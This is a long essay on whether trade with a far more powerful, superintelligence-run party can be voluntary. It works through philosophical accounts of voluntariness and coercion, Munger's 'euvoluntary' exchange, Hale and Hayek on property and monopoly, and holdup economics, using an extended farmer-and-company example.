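# Can trade with a far smarter and more powerful party be voluntary?

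## What "voluntary" can mean when one side is far stronger

A voluntary exchange is a trade that both sides enter of their own accord. Economists usually take it as a sign that both expect to gain, and many political philosophers treat it as a reason to let the result stand, however unequal. These views developed from trade between people, whose knowledge and cunning differ within limits. The gap would be far larger between people and a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

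Writers on AI disagree about what trade with far more powerful AIs would lead to. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Matthew Barnett describes a peaceful transition from sole human control of the planet to sharing power with AIs on mutually beneficial terms. The law article *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues for giving AIs economic rights because both sides would gain far more from trade than from war. One reader's first question about the article was whether the AIs would soon own everything. Others doubt that such trade would be voluntary in any sense that matters.

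Suppose a farmer owns land that is worth $200,000 to the farmer and $1,000,000 to a company run by an AI system. These amounts are their reservation prices, the lowest the farmer will accept and the highest the company will pay. The $800,000 difference is the surplus, the total gain from the trade. Any price between the two leaves both better off and only changes how they split the surplus. At $300,000, the farmer gains $100,000 and the company gains $700,000.

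Reservation prices depend on outside options, which are what each party is left with if they make no deal. Negotiators call the best of these a BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", a term that the Duke University economist Michael Munger (2011) credits to Roger Fisher and William Ury's book *Getting to Yes*. The farmer's outside option is to go on farming. If a drought ruined the farm and left the land worth only $50,000 to the farmer, the farmer's reservation price would drop to $50,000 and the surplus would grow to $950,000, though nothing about the company had changed. A large surplus therefore doesn't show that a bargain is healthy, because part of it may reflect how badly off one side would be without the deal.

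### Information, reasoning and power

To call the company "stronger" is to run together three advantages, any of which it could have without the others.

One advantage a stronger party can have is better information. Suppose a company wants to buy a farmer's land, and only the company has seen a survey that found lithium under it. The company has this advantage even if its managers are no cleverer than the farmer and the farmer could keep the land and live well on it. Showing the farmer the survey would end the advantage.

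Disclosure does not help when one side reasons far better than the other. Even if the farmer and the company both have every survey, map and price record, the company's AI could find in them what the farmer could not find in a lifetime. It could also draft a contract whose real effect appears only when clauses 12 and 340 are read together. Yet the farmer can still refuse and be no worse off than before.

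Power in bargaining means control over the other side's outside option, or what it can do if it refuses the deal. Suppose the company owns the only canal that brings water to the farm. The company has no secrets, its negotiator is not especially clever, and the farmer fully understands that the farm will fail without the canal. Wealth alone does not give a buyer this power. A trillion-dollar company has none over a farmer who gets water, customers and credit elsewhere.

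The distinction matters because reducing one of these advantages may leave the others unchanged. Thompson (2025) uses a simple economic model of a grasping superintelligence and finds that it takes less from people who can flee to a rival. Rivalry reduces the superintelligence's power over people by improving their outside option. It need not narrow the gap in knowledge or reasoning, so a person could be free to choose between two superintelligences without understanding either one's terms.

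### The rights-based account

The broadest meaning of "voluntary" doesn't help here. In standard economic theory, choosing one option over another reveals a preference for it. Liberty Matters' *Ideal Voluntariness*, an essay replying to Munger, points out that on this view even a person who gives in to the threat of a beating acts voluntarily. The essay adds that giving in this way cannot make the outcome just.

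Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher, gave a more demanding account in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that whether a choice is voluntary depends on what limited the person's options. If nature limited them, the choice is voluntary, so people who walk because they cannot fly still walk voluntarily. If other people limited them, the choice is voluntary as long as those people had a right to act as they did.

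He illustrates this with twenty-six women and twenty-six men who all rank the opposite sex in the same order. The top two marry, so nobody else can marry either of them. The next two do the same, and so on down to Z and Z′, who can marry each other or stay single. Each would have preferred any of the other twenty-five. Nozick holds that they still marry voluntarily, because everyone above them merely exercised a right to choose. He says the same of a worker who must take a job or starve, provided that everyone whose choices shaped the worker's situation acted voluntarily and within their rights. These are chiefly rights against force and fraud.

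If the company poisons the farmer's well, or forges a report that the well is failing, the sale is not voluntary on this account. But if the company lawfully buys the neighboring farms, the grain mill and the only feed store, closes them all, and then makes an offer to the farmer, who can no longer earn a living, the sale counts as voluntary. This is harder to accept than the verdict about the marriages. In Nozick's story the options vanish through the separate choices of many couples, none of whom was trying to corner Z. Here one buyer made every choice in order to corner the farmer, yet a rule that only checks each act for a rights violation treats the two cases alike. Elsewhere in the book Nozick adapts a proviso from John Locke against acquisitions that leave others worse off than if the thing had stayed unowned, but buying a few farms and a mill would hardly violate it.

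Defenders of market rights often justify these rights by saying they let people deal with one another voluntarily. Critics also commonly object that this argument is circular if "voluntary" only means that nobody violated those rights.

### The no-acceptable-alternative account

Serena Olsaretti, a political philosopher, rejects the rights-based view in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004). She defines a choice as non-voluntary if and only if the person makes it because there is no acceptable alternative, with acceptability judged by an objective standard. It does not matter who or what took the alternatives away.

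Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, retells two cases that separate voluntariness from freedom. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. She is free to leave, since nobody stops her, but she stays non-voluntarily because she would die on the way. Wendy lives happily in a city surrounded by an impassable fence. She is not free to leave, but the fence is not why she stays, so she stays voluntarily. Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, similarly explains that a worker whose only alternative is starvation still works voluntarily if they would have taken the job anyway.

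A choice can also be non-voluntary because of what the chooser believes. Colburn imagines a bank manager who opens the safe for a robber whose gun, unknown to her, is empty. She could have refused safely, but she opened the safe because she thought she couldn't, so her choice was non-voluntary. In the same way, a company could make the farmer's sale non-voluntary just by convincing the farmer that the well was about to fail, if the farmer sold to escape ruin. Colburn concludes that people need good information about their options, as well as acceptable options, to choose voluntarily.

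He also narrows the definition by counting an alternative as unacceptable only if it would seriously harm the person. A far more attractive option does not make the alternative unacceptable. So if a very rich partner offers $900,000 to a farmer who can live comfortably on the land, the farmer is not forced to accept, however hard the offer is to refuse.

In *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, de Jasay objects that Olsaretti's account allows someone to be forced without anyone forcing them. Gordon Barnes made a related point with a case that Bornschein recounts. A traveler lost in the desert meets a guide who knows the way out and says "follow me". The traveler has no acceptable alternative, but nobody has done anything unjust. Olsaretti answers that whether a choice is forced is a separate question from whether anyone has acted wrongly. This guide does no wrong, but a guide who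 demands ten years' work at subsistence wages does, because that guide has set the terms on which the traveler makes a forced choice. Bornschein is unpersuaded, since the traveler has no other options because he is lost, which is not the guide's doing. Bornschein is right about the cause of the predicament, but the guide still set the terms and could have set better ones.

### Munger's list of conditions

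Economists, Munger remarks in an essay for AIER, the American Institute for Economic Research, tend to say "since exchange is voluntary" where the rest of the world says "if". He coined the word "euvoluntary", from the Greek *eu*, good or true, for exchange that leaves no room for the "if". In his overview of the idea for AIER an exchange has to meet six conditions:

1. Each side owns what it is trading, by the ordinary conventions of ownership.
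2. Each side is able to transfer it, and they tell each other that they agree to.
3. Neither regrets the trade afterwards, in the sense that each gets at least the value it expected.
4. The trade puts no large or dangerous uncompensated costs on third parties who have not consented.
5. Neither side forces the other to trade by a threat.
6. Neither side would suffer harm from failing to trade.

An earlier version, in Munger's *Does It Matter if Exchange is "Euvoluntary"?* (2010), lacked the condition about third parties. It illustrated the last condition with a bottle of water. If a grocery store charges $1,000, the shopper goes elsewhere and pays 90 cents. Munger then imagines himself dying of thirst in the desert, with plenty of cash, when a taco truck arrives selling drinks at $1,000 each or three for $2,500. He pleads, but the driver starts to pull away, so he buys three. The driver owns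 the water, threatens nobody and sells at the advertised price. But if they don't trade, Munger dies, while the driver only loses a sale. Munger calls the sale voluntary, since he could have said no, but not euvoluntary.

*Euvoluntariness and just market exchange* (Guzmán and Munger, 2013) distinguishes ordinary power, which works by threatening aggression, from bargaining power, which is the ability to cause harm by refusing to trade. The sixth condition concerns having bargaining power, whether or not anyone uses it, and the paper compares the condition to weight classes in boxing. *A Theory of Just Market Exchange* (Guzmán and Munger, 2019) goes further and argues that even a stronger party that splits the gains equally is still both a party to the negotiation and its arbiter. By this standard, no amount of generosity from a kind AI could make its trades with desperate people euvoluntary.

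How unequal is too unequal? In words, the 2019 paper requires two things before bargaining power becomes unconscionable: the weaker side is in dire need, and the stronger side's outside option is vastly better. In symbols, the power is unconscionable when

D − d > θ(d)

where D is the value of the stronger side's outside option, d is the value of the weaker side's, and θ(d) is a threshold that rises as the weaker side becomes better off. Both values include everything a party would still have without the deal, savings and all. The theory leaves the threshold to the observer. A radical egalitarian sets it at zero and finds almost no trade euvoluntary, while a radical libertarian sets it so high that every voluntary trade passes.

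The verbal version and the formula give different results when the stronger side is strong enough. The formula's threshold depends only on the weaker side's position, so a large enough D will exceed any finite threshold, and a prosperous farmer selling to a company worth trillions could fail the formula's test without being in need. Guzmán and Munger expect the threshold to be very high for people with an ordinary middle-class life, so D should stay below it when the buyer is an ordinary rich person, but it may not when the buyer is a superintelligence. The verbal version seems better, because the company's hold over the farmer depends on how much the farmer would lose by refusing.

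The list is weaker on knowledge. If the farmer sells for $300,000 without knowing about the lithium, the farmer still gets the expected price, so the trade meets the third condition even if the farmer is furious after learning about it. The 2013 paper replaces that condition with a ban on fraud and on compulsions such as addiction, but a trade in which the buyer just keeps quiet may well meet that one too. None of the three accounts deals directly with a buyer who reasons far better than the seller.

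### Letting the deal go ahead

Suppose the company is the only bidder for the farm after the drought, and the farmer sells because the alternative is hunger. Nozick would call the sale voluntary, but Olsaretti would not. Munger would call it voluntary but not euvoluntary, and would allow it.

Munger's reason is that the weaker party's alternative is worse. In passages that National Review reprinted from the 2011 paper, he argues that the inequality that troubles an observer existed before anyone proposed a trade, and that banning the trade leaves the weaker party "marooned at his grossly inferior BATNA" (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). If the company offers $60,000 for land now worth $50,000 to the farmer, a ban costs the farmer $10,000. In the AIER overview, Munger gives the starker case of a peasant who wants to sell a cornea to save a daughter. Posting soldiers to prevent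 the sale would not save her. Bornschein makes a similar point against Olsaretti, arguing that if courts would not enforce contracts people made because they had no acceptable alternative, the very poor would find it even harder to escape poverty.

This is a strong argument against a flat ban, but it takes the bad outside option as given. If the company dried out the farm by closing its canal, a rule against buying on such terms might have kept the canal open and left the farmer better off. The argument also compares the trade only with no trade, and not with the same trade at a better price. Munger's later work with Guzmán allows for this. In their 2013 paper, they argue that some exchanges between a single buyer and a single seller are unjust, and in their 2019 paper, that the stronger side can owe the weaker both a deal and decent terms. Whether a deal that benefits both sides can still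 exploit one of them is a separate dispute.

Calling a deal "voluntary" or "not voluntary" therefore settles little. It is more useful to apply six narrower tests: whether the proposal is a threat or an offer, what the stronger side can withhold, what it knows that the weaker side does not, whether it persuaded or manipulated the weaker side, whether the weaker side could understand the terms, and how much of the gain the stronger side takes. A deal can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, the company might make no threats, hide nothing and pay the farmer $900,000, but the farmer might still sign a contract that no human could understand.

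## First test: is the proposal a threat or an offer?

A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off unless they comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they accept. The wording doesn't always show which is which. Scott Anderson's *Coercion*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a drug company with a life-saving medicine. In both cases, what happens next depends on whether the listener pays. The cases differ in how the listener would have fared without the proposal, which philosophers call the baseline.

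A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the weaker party worse off than the baseline, and an offer if it wouldn't. A robber who demands a wallet at gunpoint is making a threat, because people who keep their wallets don't normally get shot. A travel agent selling a vacation is making an offer, because a customer who refuses goes without the vacation, as people who don't pay normally do.

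Because this test depends on what happens if the farmer refuses, a good price can't turn a threat into an offer. Suppose the company tells the farmer, "Sell for $300,000 or we divert your river." Accepting would leave the farmer $100,000 ahead, but refusing would leave the farm without water. Philosophers call such mixtures of threat and offer "throffers", and under this test they are threats.

### Nozick's two baselines

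Most of the modern debate starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". Roughly, he held that the company coerces the farmer if, to stop the farmer from keeping the land, it credibly says it will make keeping the land worse than selling it, and the farmer sells partly for that reason. On this view, if the farmer refuses and the company diverts the river, the company has harmed the farmer but has only attempted coercion.

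Nozick's baseline was the "normal or natural or expected course of events". But "expected" can mean what people predict will happen or what morality requires. The two usually agree. For example, nobody predicts that they will be shot for keeping their wallet, or thinks that it would be justified. Nozick also gave a case where they differ. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, regardless of what the slave does. One day the owner says he will skip the next beating if the slave performs a certain task.

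If the slave refuses, the owner will beat him. Since the owner would have beaten him anyway, refusing leaves the slave no worse off than he could have predicted, so the proposal is an offer on the predictive baseline. Morality requires that nobody beat or own him, so the proposal is a threat on the moral baseline.

Nozick called the slave owner's proposal a threat. He said that when the moral and predicted baselines disagree, we should use the one the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten, so the moral baseline applies. In another of his cases, the same rule selects the predicted baseline. A drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 suddenly demands an unpleasant favor as well. If we assume that morality requires him to supply nothing, the addict prefers the predicted baseline, which is the usual sale. Compared with that, the new demand is a threat.

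The rule fits both cases, but it is hard to see why preferences should matter only when the baselines disagree. Michael Gorr proposed letting preferences decide in every case. Anderson objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that electric companies would then be coercing customers whenever they cut them off for not paying, because customers would prefer free electricity.

The predictive baseline has a more serious problem when one side is much stronger, because that side can shape what the other expects. The slave can predict the beating only because the owner has beaten him every day. Similarly, the company could divert the river in March without warning, then in June offer $60,000 for land that is now worth only $50,000 to the farmer. By June the farmer expects to have no water, so refusing would leave the farmer no worse off than expected. On the predictive baseline, the proposal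 is therefore an offer, even though the company has already carried out what would have been its threat.

### Frankfurt's subtraction baseline

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt also objected to the predictive baseline in 1973. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they expected, but he is only making a less attractive offer. Frankfurt suggested comparing a proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. Without the merchant, the customers could not have bought his goods at any price, so the higher price is still an offer.

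On its own, this idea would excuse anyone who merely withholds help. Frankfurt therefore made an exception for a proposer who has the other person "in his power". *Coercion* (2026), a set of class notes on his essay, gives three conditions for this exception: the person can't readily get the benefit elsewhere, they need it to avoid a serious decline in their welfare, and the proposer demands something unfair or improper in return. Someone who will provide a life-saving drug only if the patient commits a crime is making a threat, even though the patient would have had no drug without him.

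Frankfurt also held that most people who give in to threats are not coerced. He thought coercion requires a desire so strong that the victim can't stop it from deciding what they do. A farmer who calmly works out that selling is better than losing the river would be submitting to a threat without being coerced. Few philosophers have agreed with him, and the condition is poorly suited to trade because almost no threat made to a level-headed business owner would count as coercion.

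The subtraction baseline can classify the June proposal from the company that diverted the river in March as a threat, but only if we subtract more than the proposal itself. If we remove just the proposal, the river is still gone. If we remove the company from the region altogether, the river comes back, but the cheap fertilizer it sells and the road it built disappear too. If the company runs half the local economy, nobody could say with any confidence what the farm would be worth without it.

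### Wertheimer's two conditions

The political philosopher Alan Wertheimer relies on morality instead of prediction. In *Coercion* (1987), he argues that a proposal is coercive when it meets two conditions. First, it must be wrongful, meaning that the proposer says refusal will leave the other person worse off than they ought to be, which usually involves violating their rights. Second, the person must have no reasonable choice but to give in.

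The second condition prevents a minor wrong from invalidating a major agreement. If a court would reopen the river within a week, the company's threat is still wrongful, but the farmer could reasonably refuse and go to court. If the company can ruin the harvest before a judge hears the case, the farmer doesn't have that option. The same threat can therefore become coercive when the party making it can act faster and plan better.

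A moral baseline also handles the case of the river diverted in March. If the farmer had a right to the water in February, the farmer still has that right in June, even if everyone has become used to drought. The company then owes the farmer the water, so a proposal that leaves the farmer without it is a threat.

But the moral baseline identifies only wrongs by the party making the proposal. In the Denver University Law Review's *Symposium on Coercion* (1997), Wertheimer distinguishes what a particular person owes someone from what society owes them. A just society might owe a destitute farmer a better life even if no individual buyer does. He also describes a passerby who asks a drowning stranger for $10,000 to rescue them. On the moral baseline, this proposal is a threat if the passerby has a duty to rescue for free and an offer if not, though the stranger is in the same position either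 way.

### Zimmerman's coercive offers

Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, tries to explain the slave case without a theory of rights. He keeps the predicted course of events as the baseline and accepts that the slave owner makes a genuine offer. But he argues that an offer can coerce if the proposer actively prevents the recipient from having a different, feasible starting point that the recipient would strongly prefer. The slave would strongly prefer to be free, and the owner stops him. Freeing the slave would be expensive for the owner, but Zimmerman doesn't accept expense as an excuse for blocking an alternative.

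Zimmerman imagines two factory owners on an island where all the jobs are much worse than those on the mainland. The first owner kidnaps a worker, leaves him on the beach and plans to offer him a job the next day. The second owner happens to find the worker and offers him an equally bad job. He thinks that both owners exploit the worker, because both take advantage of his misfortune, but only the kidnapper coerces him.

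Zimmerman imagines someone who knows that a friend is going boating and can't swim, and who secretly removes the life jacket. If the boat capsizes and he offers a rescue in return for the friend's life savings, the offer is coercive even though he didn't throw the friend into the water. A second case is closer to the farmer's position. A trader corners the market in penicillin and charges an infected patient an outrageous price. Zimmerman is inclined to call this coercion, but the same price would only be exploitation if chance had destroyed everyone else's penicillin.

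Anderson suspects that the dispute over whether offers can coerce is partly about how to use the word "coerce", since the coercion seems to lie in whatever blocked the better alternatives. That seems right, and it makes Zimmerman's test more useful, because the test draws attention to what the proposer did before the proposal.

It is hard to decide what counts as preventing. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander gave an example, which appears in a short encyclopedia entry also called *Coercive Wage Offers*. Workers would strongly prefer to start out owning their employer's capital. The employer could give it to them and doesn't, so in a sense the employer prevents it, which makes every wage offer coercive. Zimmerman distinguishes preventing from merely not helping, but he admits that the line is hard to draw. When workers in Youngstown, Ohio, tried to buy the steel plant that its owners were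 closing, no one would lend them the money. Zimmerman leaves open whether the lenders prevented the purchase or just failed to help.

### Anderson's focus on power

Anderson thinks these accounts focus too much on the victim's situation. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, he observes that a man with a gun and a child with a toy water pistol might say the same words with the same intentions, yet only the man can coerce anybody. On his view, coercion is the use of power over another person to constrain what they do, and we can identify it without a baseline or a judgment of wrongdoing. For example, a police officer who tells a robber "drop the gun or I'll shoot" is coercing the robber, but justifiably.

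Anderson also objects that baseline accounts treat the coercer like a natural disaster that sets up a hard choice and then vanishes. A real coercer picks the target, can raise the demand, and can come back. If the farmer sells one field to get the river back, the company can divert the river again next year, and the company now owns a field next door. It might not even have to mention the river, just as warships anchored offshore conveyed much of the threat in gunboat diplomacy. Lovett (2024) argues in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion* that coercion is objectionable because it creates such inequalities of power, and so relationships in which one side is subordinate to the other.

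Anderson builds his account of coercion around force and violence. He expects that it could extend to economic power, but he doesn't work out how. A superintelligence would have enormous power over everyone it dealt with, so if having power were enough for coercion, even its smallest purchase would be coercive. Anderson's account avoids this result because it requires the coercer to use the power to constrain someone. With economic power, though, it is harder to tell when that has happened.

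### Three ways to get the farm

Three versions of the land sale show how the accounts differ. In each, the farm is the farmer's only source of income and no one else wants to buy it.

In the first, the farmer has a right to the river, and the company says "sell or we divert it".

In the second case, the company takes over every local business that buys the farmer's crops and orders them all to buy elsewhere. The land's value to the farmer falls from $200,000 to $50,000. The company then offers $150,000 for it, which is three times what the land is now worth to the farmer but $50,000 less than it was worth before.

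In the third case, the company sells better food at lower prices, and the farmer's customers switch. The land's value again falls to $50,000, and the company again offers $150,000 for it.

| Account | "Sell or we divert your river" | Buys up the customers, then makes an offer | Has better products, then makes an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Threat | Offer, unless the purchases wronged the farmer | Offer |
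| Frankfurt | Threat | Threat if the price is unfair | Threat if the price is unfair |
| Wertheimer | Threat; coercive if the farmer can't reasonably refuse | Offer, unless the purchases wronged the farmer | Offer |
| Zimmerman | Coercive threat | Coercive offer | Offer, if competing isn't "preventing" |
| Anderson | Coercive | Coercive if economic power counts | Not coercive |

The accounts agree about the river case but disagree about the customers case. By the time the company makes its proposal, the farmer expects to have no customers and has no right to any, so the proposal is an offer on both of Nozick's baselines. It is also an offer on Wertheimer's baseline, unless the purchases broke some duty to the farmer, for example under competition law. Frankfurt's conditions concern the farmer's dependence and need and the price, but not how the farmer became dependent, so they treat the second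 and third versions alike unless the history affects what price is fair.

Zimmerman's account does better here, because the company took away a starting point the farmer wanted to keep. But Zimmerman words the account in two ways, and they give different answers if the company offers $250,000 after buying up the customers. In one passage, he requires the blocked alternative to be better than the terms on offer. The farmer then isn't coerced, since $250,000 is more than the land was ever worth to the farmer. Zimmerman's final definition requires only that the alternative be better than the farmer's situation when the offer is made, so the farmer is coerced. The first wording seems closer to the truth, because the farmer would have sold for $250,000 anyway. The company still gained from buying up the customers, because a farmer who had them could have held out for more of the $800,000 surplus.

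The company with the better products also took the farmer's customers. Can Zimmerman clear it of coercion? His example of two prosecutors helps somewhat. One charges a suspect with heroin trafficking because he thinks he can prove it, and only later thinks of offering a plea bargain. The other has a weak case and brings the same charge to scare the suspect into a bargain. Zimmerman finds only the second offer coercive, which suggests that intention matters, though he isn't sure it always does.

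Intention would be hard to establish for a company run by a superintelligence. The company would probably foresee the farm's failure whether or not it wanted the land, so foresight is weak evidence of intention. A more useful test is whether the company would have done the same thing if it had no interest in the land. It would still sell better food, but it would be unlikely to buy a flour mill and order it to stop using the nearest wheat unless it had some other purpose.

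This suggests setting the baseline before the stronger side began interfering with the weaker side's options, rather than at the moment of the proposal. Under that rule, the diverted river and the lost customers count against the company, but ordinary competition does not. The rule works less well when the changes are slow and have many causes. If a thousand AI-run companies each made the farm slightly less viable over twenty years, there might be no earlier date to use as the baseline and no single company to blame.

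### Does a moral baseline assume too much?

Suppose the farmer and the company disagree about who owns the river. If the farmer owns it, "sell or we divert it" is a threat on the moral baseline. If the company owns it, the company is only refusing to give away its own water. The farmer stands to lose the same crops either way, but we can't classify the proposal without first settling who owns the river.

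Zimmerman thinks this makes a moralized account nearly useless. People argue about whether low wages are coercive because they think coercion would be a reason to object to them. If they first have to decide whether the wages are just, he says, nobody will care whether the wages are coercive. Kiener, in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports two related criticisms, that moralized accounts are circular and that they explain things in the wrong order. A threat may be wrong because it coerces, in which case its wrongness can't be what makes it coercive.

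If the moral baseline just follows the law, a far stronger party may be able to move it, as a company would by getting the water law rewritten. Wertheimer can reply that moral rights don't change whenever a legislature votes, but then people need some way to agree on what those rights are. They disagree widely, and the legal economist Robert Hale even claimed that property law itself coerces.

Wertheimer replies in the Denver University Law Review that a neutral definition only postpones the moral argument. Anyone who uses one must still say whether that kind of coercion should cancel the agreement. He writes that we can "pay the moral price up front" or later. In an example he borrows from Frankfurt, police get a confession by threatening to beat a prisoner. A court may throw out the confession as coerced, while the prisoner's accomplices think he should have kept quiet. No further fact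 about the pressure on him will settle both questions, because the court is deciding what evidence to admit and the accomplices are deciding what excuses a betrayal.

Wertheimer's reply is a good one to anyone who hopes that a definition will show which contracts should stand. Zimmerman can show that the company's offer is coercive in his sense, but he needs a moral argument to show that the farmer should get the land back. But Wertheimer's reply doesn't show that the moral argument has to come first. Anderson notes that governments stop private groups from enforcing their will on others even when the groups have noble aims, which requires recognizing the technique before judging its purpose. We can also check much of what matters in a deal with a stronger party before making a moral judgment. People who disagree about who owns the river can still agree that the company diverted it in March,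 made its offer in June and could do the same again next year.

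## Second test: what can the stronger side withhold?

Suppose the company owns the canal outright and owes the farmer nothing. Judged against a moral baseline, "sell us the land or find your water elsewhere" is then not a threat, but the farmer may still have to sell. So what the stronger side controls matters, as well as what it proposes.

Without water, the land is worth $50,000 to the farmer instead of $200,000. If the farmer could drill a well for $30,000, the company could charge at most $30,000 for its water. If there is no groundwater, the company could charge up to $150,000, or refuse to sell water and buy the land for a little over $50,000. The two cases differ only in the cost of the nearest substitute.

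### Hale's argument that property coerces

The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale thought that this power to withhold is present in all trade, and that the state supplies most of it. *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (Hale, 1923) reviews a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the government to stop private people from compelling one another and, with a few exceptions, to leave the economy alone. Hale thought Carver's system was full of compulsion that Carver had not noticed.

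His argument starts with a person who owns nothing and must eat. No law forbids eating in general, but property law forbids him to eat any of the food that actually exists without its owner's consent, because all of it belongs to somebody. Owners rarely give food to people who can't pay. He also can't legally farm any land without its owner's consent. He could try making goods to sell, but that takes machinery, and the people who own the machinery usually keep what it produces. His remaining option is to work for an employer, on terms the employer accepts. Hale concludes that the law itself pushes him into wage work, under threat of starvation.

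Carver described the protection of property as only preventing non-owners from using force. Hale answers that the law also stops people who use no force. If the farmer opened the canal gate without hurting anyone, the company could still call the police. The company can withhold water because the state will enforce its refusal.

Hale thought this coercion ran in both directions. Customers can withhold money, and workers can withhold labor. An employer feeds a horse because a starved horse works badly, but pays a worker more than subsistence mostly because the worker might otherwise leave. In Hale's terms, the worker has coerced the employer. Everyone's income then depends on how much damage they could do by withholding what they have, compared with the damage others could do to them.

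### If every bargain is coercive

The obvious objection is that Hale uses "coercion" too broadly. In his smallest example, a buyer pays five cents for a bag of peanuts to escape the legal duty not to eat them. If both the peanut seller and the robber use coercion, then calling robbery coercive doesn't explain what is wrong with it.

Hale anticipated this and said that calling an act coercive does not condemn it. Suppose a driver says, "Pay me a thousand dollars and I'll take care not to run you over." Most people would call that a threat, and Hale suspects this is because the driver already has a duty to take care. But defining coercion by such duties leads to the same circularity that critics find in moral baselines.

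A defender of Hale can also say that his account sorts cases by degree. He writes that an employer's threat to withhold wages works in proportion to how hard it is to get wages from someone else. The peanut buyer can go to another stall or go hungry until dinner, so the seller's hold is worth about five cents. By the same measure, the canal owner's hold over the farmer is worth $30,000 if the farmer can drill a well and $150,000 if he can't. Sorting cases this way is more useful than saying only that everybody coerces everybody.

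The argument has come back into use. *Are Markets Coercive?*, from the Substack newsletter bleedingheartlibertarian, notes that progressive legal scholars and "post-liberal" conservatives such as Sohrab Ahmari both quote Hale and treat the argument as an indictment of capitalism. Hale's text doesn't fully support that reading. He says that moving control of a factory from its owner to public officials or a union would change who exercises legal constraint, but not how much of it there is. In a later essay, *Bargaining, Duress, and Economic Liberty*, he again makes the limited claim that freedom of contract involves more coercion, and more law, than people generally realize. That shows that the canal owner's power is partly a legal creation, which a legislature could allot differently. Hale thought that deciding whether it should do so required considering incentives to work, save and take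 risks.

### Hayek's spring in the desert

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek wanted to keep the word "coercion" for much rarer cases. In *Hayek's Response to Hamowy's Critique*, he says that the terms a seller sets for a service are normally not coercive, however important the service and however high the price. The seller has added an option that the buyer wouldn't otherwise have. On this view, a company that brings water to a dry valley and charges a fortune for it has coerced no one.

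Hayek made an exception for the owner of a spring in an oasis. *Hayek's Conception of Freedom* quotes the passage, in which people settle at the oasis on the assumption that they can always buy water at a reasonable price. Then a second spring dries up, and they must do whatever the owner demands or die. Hayek calls this a clear case of coercion. He adds that a monopolist who cannot withhold an "indispensable supply" cannot coerce anyone, however unpleasant the demands.

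So a monopoly on opera tickets or on a particular phone doesn't qualify. The canal might, if the farmer has no other source of water or income. Hayek admitted that the line between the oasis and an ordinary high price was hard to state exactly, and his reason for drawing it isn't obvious. Like an ordinary seller, the spring owner has added to the settlers' options, since without the spring they would have no water. By the reasoning Hayek applies everywhere else, that should settle the matter in the owner's favor.

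Stricter libertarians object that Hayek defines coercion too broadly. An essay from the Mises Institute complains that his definition covers both physical violence and peaceful conduct such as a spouse's nagging, which the other spouse can escape by leaving. An oasis owner who refuses to sell water also uses no violence, but someone who needs the water would die in the desert if they left.

The best defense of Hayek's exception is probably that the settlers came because they expected to buy water at a reasonable price. The owner's power over them appeared only after they had built houses and given up whatever they had elsewhere. They lost the position they had before they moved, and to that extent the owner is profiting from their reliance and not just selling them something new. Hale's scale leaves this out because it measures how dependent people are today, not how they became dependent.

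### Holdup

Economists model how people become dependent by investing. Suppose the farmer can spend $60,000 to plant an orchard that will yield $100,000 of fruit, but only with water from the company's canal. The water costs the company nothing, so planting the orchard would leave the two of them $40,000 better off in total.

If the farmer instead plants first and bargains later, the $60,000 is already spent when the two sides divide the $100,000 of fruit. An even split gives the farmer $50,000, which is a $10,000 loss. A farmer who foresees this won't plant, so both sides lose their share of the $40,000 profit.

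This problem is called holdup. It can arise without malice or even a very harsh bargain, because an even split, which sounds fair, is enough to cause it. After planting, the parties split the $60,000 the farmer spent as well as the $40,000 gain. If they had agreed on terms before planting, they would have split only the gain, and the farmer would have got back the $60,000 plus $20,000. A farmer who expects an even split afterwards will turn down every project that returns less than twice its cost.

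The problem is less severe when the investment is worth more elsewhere. If the farmer could dig up the trees and sell them for $30,000, only the other $70,000 would depend on the company. Splitting that $70,000 evenly would give the farmer $65,000 in all, enough to make the orchard worth planting.

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printing press. The owner installs it for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 in fixed costs and $1,500 in running costs. The only other publisher who could use the press where it stands would pay $3,500. After installation, the first publisher can plead hard times and cut its payment to just over $3,500, and the owner will still do better by accepting than by switching. The owner therefore stands to lose up to $2,000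 a day. Without the second publisher, the loss could reach $3,000 a day, because moving the press elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of only $1,000 a day after running costs.

The press owner can do the same thing back. A newspaper that misses a day's edition loses heavily, so the owner can invent a breakdown and ask for more money. The owner can even threaten to remove the press in breach of contract, because a court would act too slowly to save the edition. Klein and colleagues suggest this is why newspapers tend to own their presses, while book publishers, who can delay a book until they find another printer, tend not to.

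This power differs from ordinary monopoly because it arises after the parties sign, from the cost of switching. There may have been dozens of willing printers when they signed. Similarly, a farmer who could have chosen among ten AI-run suppliers last year may be tied to one of them now, even though the number of suppliers hasn't changed.

### Contracts, shared ownership and second suppliers

A long contract is the natural remedy. If the company promises twenty years of water at a fixed price before the farmer plants anything, it has nothing left to bargain over. But nobody can write down every contingency, and enforcement is slow and expensive. Klein and colleagues therefore expect people to also rely on the threat of taking their future business elsewhere. That threat restrains a printer who needs the publisher's business next year much more than it restrains a trillion-dollar company that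 would lose one farm's water bill.

Long contracts can also create the problem they were meant to prevent. *Asset Specificity and Holdups* (Klein, 2009) describes how General Motors signed a long contract to buy car bodies only from Fisher Body, so that Fisher could invest in special equipment without fear. The price was Fisher's costs plus a margin. When General Motors later wanted Fisher to build plants next to its assembly lines, Fisher resisted until General Motors agreed to pay half of the new investment. The pricing formula stayed the same, even though it was meant to reward Fisher for its own capital. General Motors had little choice because the contract barred it from buying elsewhere.

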